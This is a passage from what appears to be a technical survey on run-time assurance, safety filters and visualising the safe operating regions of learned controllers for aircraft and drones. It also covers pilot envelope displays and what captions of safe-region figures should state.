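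The standard requires the designer to calculate the system's *coverage*, the set of operating points where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. Suppose the recovery controller in the running example has a certified region from −0.77 to 0.77, but the monitor's sensor works only from −0.5 to 1. The coverage then runs from −0.5 to 0.77, and the standard forbids operation outside it. The designer must also allow for every delay between the sensor reading and the completed recovery.

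According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. This moves the burden of proof from the network to simpler components and lets the manufacturer update the network after certification with few changes to the rest of the system. The standard also warns against using run-time assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex function.

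### Needless interventions

ASTM asks designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms. The U.S. Air Force similarly requires its collision avoidance system to activate only when a ground collision would otherwise occur. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares filters by the share of steps that break a limit and by the total squared change to the proposed controls. Both measures are necessary because a filter that never acts has a perfect score on the second.

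Neural Simplex, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes, lets the safe controller send limited information to the learned one to reduce needless interventions. A learned controller that keeps adapting during operation may treat the filter's corrections as errors in the aircraft's response and try to cancel them. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) prevents this by removing the effect of the filter's corrections from the error signal that drives the learning.

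### Chattering at the boundary

A switching monitor can alternate rapidly between controllers. In the running example, suppose the learned controller always proposes zero and the trusted controller is the clipped −1.5x, with its region |x| ≤ 0.9. At x = 0.3, the monitor accepts the proposal, which moves the state to 0.6. At 0.6, the proposal would move the state to 1.2, outside the region, so the trusted controller takes over and returns the state to 0.3. The two controllers then alternate at every step, and the control jumps between 0 and −0.9.

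One remedy is to return control only when |x| is below 0.05. The trusted controller then takes over once every eight steps instead of every two, but the state still never settles at the target.

A barrier filter with h(x) = 0.9 − |x| and γ = 0.5 avoids the jumps in this example. It lets the state rise smoothly towards 0.9 and holds it there with a control close to −0.9. But a single error of 0.1 at that point is enough to lose control of the system. Filters can also chatter, which Jäger and colleagues list as a drawback of those that optimise at run time.

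### Wrong state estimates

Every check so far assumes that the monitor has the correct state. If the estimate is 0.8 but may be off by 0.05, the real state could be 0.85, and only controls below −0.7 are certain to keep it recoverable. The system doubles the estimation error, so the limit on the control tightens by twice the error.

Zongo and Wei studied the problem in simulated traffic of about 65 delivery drones with degraded satellite navigation. A trained policy chose whether each drone slowed down, held its speed or accelerated. They defined a near-collision as two drones coming within 100 metres of each other. Two safeguards used the same worst-case estimate of the traffic, in which other drones were closer and approaching faster than they appeared. The *action filter* replaced the policy's chosen action if that action failed a barrier condition. The *observation filter* gave the worst-case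 estimate to the policy and used the action it chose.

The action filter brought no measurable improvement. At its most pessimistic setting, it overrode almost every decision when navigation was only slightly degraded, without making the traffic safer. The observation filter reduced near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode on average. When navigation worked perfectly, however, its unwarranted pessimism raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08.

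Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the barrier condition looks only one step ahead, so its overrides interrupted the multi-step manoeuvres the policy had learned. The condition also assumes that the other drone's speed stays fixed, although that drone is choosing actions too. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this hand-designed barrier than against action filters in general. Zongo and Wei note that a valid action filter can guarantee safety whatever the policy does, whereas an observation filter depends on the policy responding well to the corrected observations.

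## Drawing safe regions in two and more dimensions

A run-time monitor only has to check whether each state is inside the safe region, but engineers and pilots also need to see where the boundary lies. In the running example, the region is an interval, so its two endpoints describe it completely. A region with two state variables can be drawn in full on a page, but any drawing of a region with more than two leaves something out.

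### Phase portraits

A *phase portrait* plots two state variables against each other and shows the trajectories from many starting states. Engineers usually add contours of a Lyapunov function V, which are the edges of its sublevel sets. The trajectories should cross these contours only inwards.

In the earlier system, the next position is x₁ + x₂ and the next speed is x₂ + u. Under the policy u = −0.5x₁ − x₂, the system starting at rest at position 1 spirals inwards through (1, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5), (0, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0). The controller works, but circles around the target are the wrong contours for it, because the first step crosses them outwards, raising the squared distance from 1 to 1.25. With V(x) = (x₁ + x₂)² + x₂², the contours are tilted ellipses, and V halves at every step from every state.

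If the control limit is |u| ≤ 1, the policy respects it wherever V is at most 2, so this ellipse is a certified region. The envelope is larger than the ellipse. For example, a start at rest at position 1.9 has V = 3.61, but |u| never exceeds 0.95 and the trajectory converges. Similarly, in a pendulum phase portrait by Yang and colleagues, many trajectories that start outside the certified contour still reach the upright position when the motor is fairly strong.

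With more than two variables, trajectories generally leave the plotted plane. The plot then shows only their projections, which can cross one another or cross a contour outwards even when the proof is correct. An exception occurs when the pendulum's controller measures only the angle. The state then includes two estimation errors, but Yang and colleagues design the observer so that a correct estimate stays correct. Trajectories that start with no estimation error therefore stay in the plane of angle and speed, so the portrait can be read as usual.

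### Grids of simulated outcomes

An engineer can draw the safe region without a Lyapunov function by simulating the closed loop from a grid of evenly spaced starting states and colouring each point by its outcome. Runs that have neither converged nor failed when the simulation ends need their own colour. Otherwise slow failures, such as the growing oscillations of the six masses, would look like successes.

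A grid can miss unsafe starts that lie between its points. In the earlier example with a wall at −0.1, a grid with a spacing of 0.25 has safe points at 0.5 and 0.75. A plotting program that colours the space between them as safe would hide the starts from 0.6 to 0.725, whose trajectories go through the wall.

A finer grid takes more simulations, so *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness* refines only the edge, by repeatedly halving the interval between a state inside the envelope and one outside it. Ten halvings locate the edge about a thousand times more precisely than the grid does. This works if there is only one edge. In the wall example, bisection between 0 and 1 would test 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, find them all safe, put the edge at 1, and miss every gap in between.

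For a planner that samples its actions, the engineer repeats the run at each grid point to estimate the probability map introduced earlier. The number of steps in each run matters because a run with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each step has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps and a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

The number of runs per point matters too. A map with 50 × 50 points and 100 runs at each takes 250,000 simulations. Even so, if the true failure rate is 1 per cent everywhere, about 37 per cent of the points will show no failures, and the map will have patches that look perfectly safe by chance.

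### Slices and projections

A *slice* shows two variables and fixes all the others at chosen values. A *projection* leaves the others free and marks a point as safe if at least one combination of their values makes it safe.

For the certified ellipse above, the slice at zero speed contains positions up to 1.41, whereas the projection onto position contains positions up to 2. At position 1.9, only speeds from −1.26 to −0.64 are certified, so the system must already be moving towards the target. The projection marks 1.9 as safe without showing this condition.

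A slice at zero speed and a projection are both misleading for the car near a wall. Both mark a position two feet from the wall as safe, the projection because some speeds are safe there. But if the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it can stop within two feet only from speeds below about 7 miles per hour.

A more cautious picture marks a point as safe only if it is safe for every value of the hidden variables within a stated range. For the ellipse, positions up to 1.2 are certified for every speed between −0.2 and 0.2. This gives a usable rule, provided the speed stays in that range.

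### Why a large slice can belong to a tiny region

Suppose several copies of the running example share one power supply, so that the squares of their controls can add up to at most 1. Full power directed straight at the target changes the state's distance r from it to 2r − 1, which is smaller than r only if r is below 1. The recoverable set is therefore a ball of radius 1. Its share of the enclosing box, in which each variable runs from −1 to 1, falls quickly with the number of copies:

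| State variables | Share of the box that the ball fills |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% |
| 4 | 30.8% |
| 6 | 8.1% |
| 8 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

For every row, a two-dimensional slice through the centre is the same disc, which fills 78.5 per cent of its square. The projection is that disc too, so comparing the two pictures does not reveal the problem. With six variables, only 31 per cent of the combinations of the four hidden variables are safe even at the centre of the disc, and 1.1 per cent are safe at a point 0.9 from the centre.

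The size of the disc depends on where the slice is taken. If the four hidden variables are all 0.4, the disc's radius shrinks to 0.6, and if they are all 0.5, the disc disappears.

Yang and colleagues show two slices of their certified region for the quadrotor with lidar and call the region "decently large". The system has eight state variables, counting the estimation errors. The region fills only about seven millionths of its eight-dimensional box, based on Shi and colleagues' figure for its volume. Both descriptions can be right, because an ellipsoid that reaches 38 per cent of the way to each face of the box would have this volume, while its central two-dimensional slices would each fill 11 per cent of their rectangles.

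Two slices also cover only two of the 28 pairs of variables, and the captions do not give the values of the other six variables. The contour also does not mark where the controller stops working. In simulation, the controller steered the quadrotor to the desired height from most states in the box.

### A figure with nested regions

Perez and colleagues illustrate their planner with a weighted tail on a system with two state variables, so their figure needs neither slices nor projections. It draws eight sets separately:

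- the largest set in which some control can keep the system within its limits;
- the small set Ω around the target;
- the set from which ten steps can reach Ω;
- five certified regions, one for each weight.

The caption gives both horizons, the constant d and all five weights so that readers can interpret each gap. A heavier weight narrows the gap between a certified region and the ten-step set, but narrowing the gap between the ten-step set and the largest set requires a longer horizon or a larger Ω.

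The figure omits the simulated envelope, so it cannot show whether a heavier weight enlarges both the certified region and the envelope or, as in the running example, only the certified region. It also assumes an exact model with no disturbance.

### Bertsekas's curve and tangent

Bertsekas plots the Newton step described earlier on a graph whose horizontal axis represents cost estimates instead of states. For the running example without the control limit, a point K on this axis stands for the estimate Kx². The graph shows the diagonal and the curve F(K) = 1 + 4K/(1 + K), which starts at 1 when K = 0, levels off towards 5 and crosses the diagonal at the optimal value, 4.236.

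The tangent to the curve at K represents the one-step lookahead policy, and it meets the diagonal at the policy's cost. At K = 2, the tangent has a slope of 0.44 and meets the diagonal at 5. At K = 0.5, the slope is 1.78, so the line rises faster than the diagonal and meets it only at −1.86, which cannot be a cost.

The slope is the square of the factor by which the policy multiplies the state, so a slope above 1 means the state grows and the policy is unstable.

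Each extra step of lookahead adds a stair to the picture. Starting from K = 0.5, the stair goes up to the curve at 2.33, then across to the diagonal. The tangent to the curve at K = 2.33 has a slope of 0.36, so two-step lookahead is stable. For a truncated rollout, the stairs go up to the base policy's straight line instead of the curve. The curve is almost flat on the right, so high estimates do little harm in this example.

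With two state variables, a quadratic estimate has three coefficients. F maps these to three new ones, so a full graph would need six axes. Bertsekas acknowledges that the pictures work only in one dimension, and he uses them to suggest conjectures and proofs for the general case. An engineer could still vary one coefficient and hold the rest fixed, but this slice through the set of estimates would have the same drawbacks as a slice through the states.

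The picture has no axis for the state, so it cannot show a safe operating envelope even in one dimension. With the limit |u| ≤ 1 restored, the envelope has an edge at |x| = 1, which the picture does not show.

### Envelope displays for pilots

A pilot has to read the limits at a glance, usually from separate scales for speed, climb and bank. Lombaerts and colleagues compute a safe region in two variables, airspeed and flight path angle, then take two slices through the aircraft's current state to get the limits they display. One slice gives the lowest and highest safe speeds at the current flight path angle, and the other gives the limits on vertical speed at the current airspeed.

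These limits hold only if one variable changes at a time. If the region were a disc of radius 1 and the aircraft were at its centre, each scale would show limits of −1 and 1. A move to 0.8 on both scales would be within both limits but outside the disc. The display therefore has to update the limits as the aircraft moves.

A slice can also be empty. If the aircraft is climbing too steeply to hold any speed, the speed scale has no limits to show. Lombaerts and colleagues then take the limits from a point on a box inside the region, so the pilot sees sensible markings, but for a different state from the aircraft's own. Twenty airline pilots flew with the display in an exploratory simulator study, which concluded that it could significantly improve their awareness of the situation.

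*Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications* (de Rooij, Van Baelen et al., 2023) tested whether pilots benefit from seeing the envelope as well as feeling it. In all flights, the side stick became stiffer or moved as the aircraft approached a limit. The new display added yellow and red limits for airspeed, load factor, bank angle and angle of attack, with bars that thickened as the force on the stick grew.

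Fifteen Airbus pilots and one simulator instructor each flew 12 approaches with most of the aircraft's automatic protections switched off. The approaches combined two airports, three events (windshear, a late change of runway and an aborted landing) and the old and new displays. Half the participants used the new display first.

The pilots preferred the new display and understood the forces on the stick better with it. They also spent slightly less time outside the envelope, but the objective measures showed no clear improvement overall. Two pilots using the new display each crashed once when they failed to recover from a stall in windshear. One said he had relied on the angle-of-attack indication instead of following the standard procedure.

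Two crashes are too few to show that the display is dangerous. Each display was used in 32 windshear approaches, and if both were equally safe, two crashes would both happen with the new one about a quarter of the time. Both pilots who crashed had also used the new display first, so they had less practice. Still, the crashes are a reason to test whether an envelope display draws attention away from a procedure that already works. De Rooij and colleagues recommend improving the design, removing indications that pilots did not use, and testing realistic bank limits, since their experiment set the maximum at 30 degrees and Airbus uses 67.

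### What a figure should state

A figure of a safe region should show the certified, simulated and recoverable sets as separate outlines. If the recoverable set is unknown, the caption should state this, because readers may otherwise take the outermost contour for a physical limit. For a slice, the caption needs the values of the fixed variables. For a projection, it needs the range of the hidden variables, and whether a marked point is safe for all values in that range or only for some.

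A report of a safe region mapped on a grid should state the grid spacing and, if the planner samples, the number of runs per point. It should also state and explain the time horizon, because a short horizon can distort the region. The region looks too large if the test is whether the state stays within its limits, and too small if the test is whether it can return to a safe state. For example, Lombaerts and colleagues mark a climb or descent rate in red if the aircraft cannot return to steady flight within five seconds, even if it could in six.

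The caption should also give the largest disturbance assumed, even if it is zero, because disturbances shrink all three sets.
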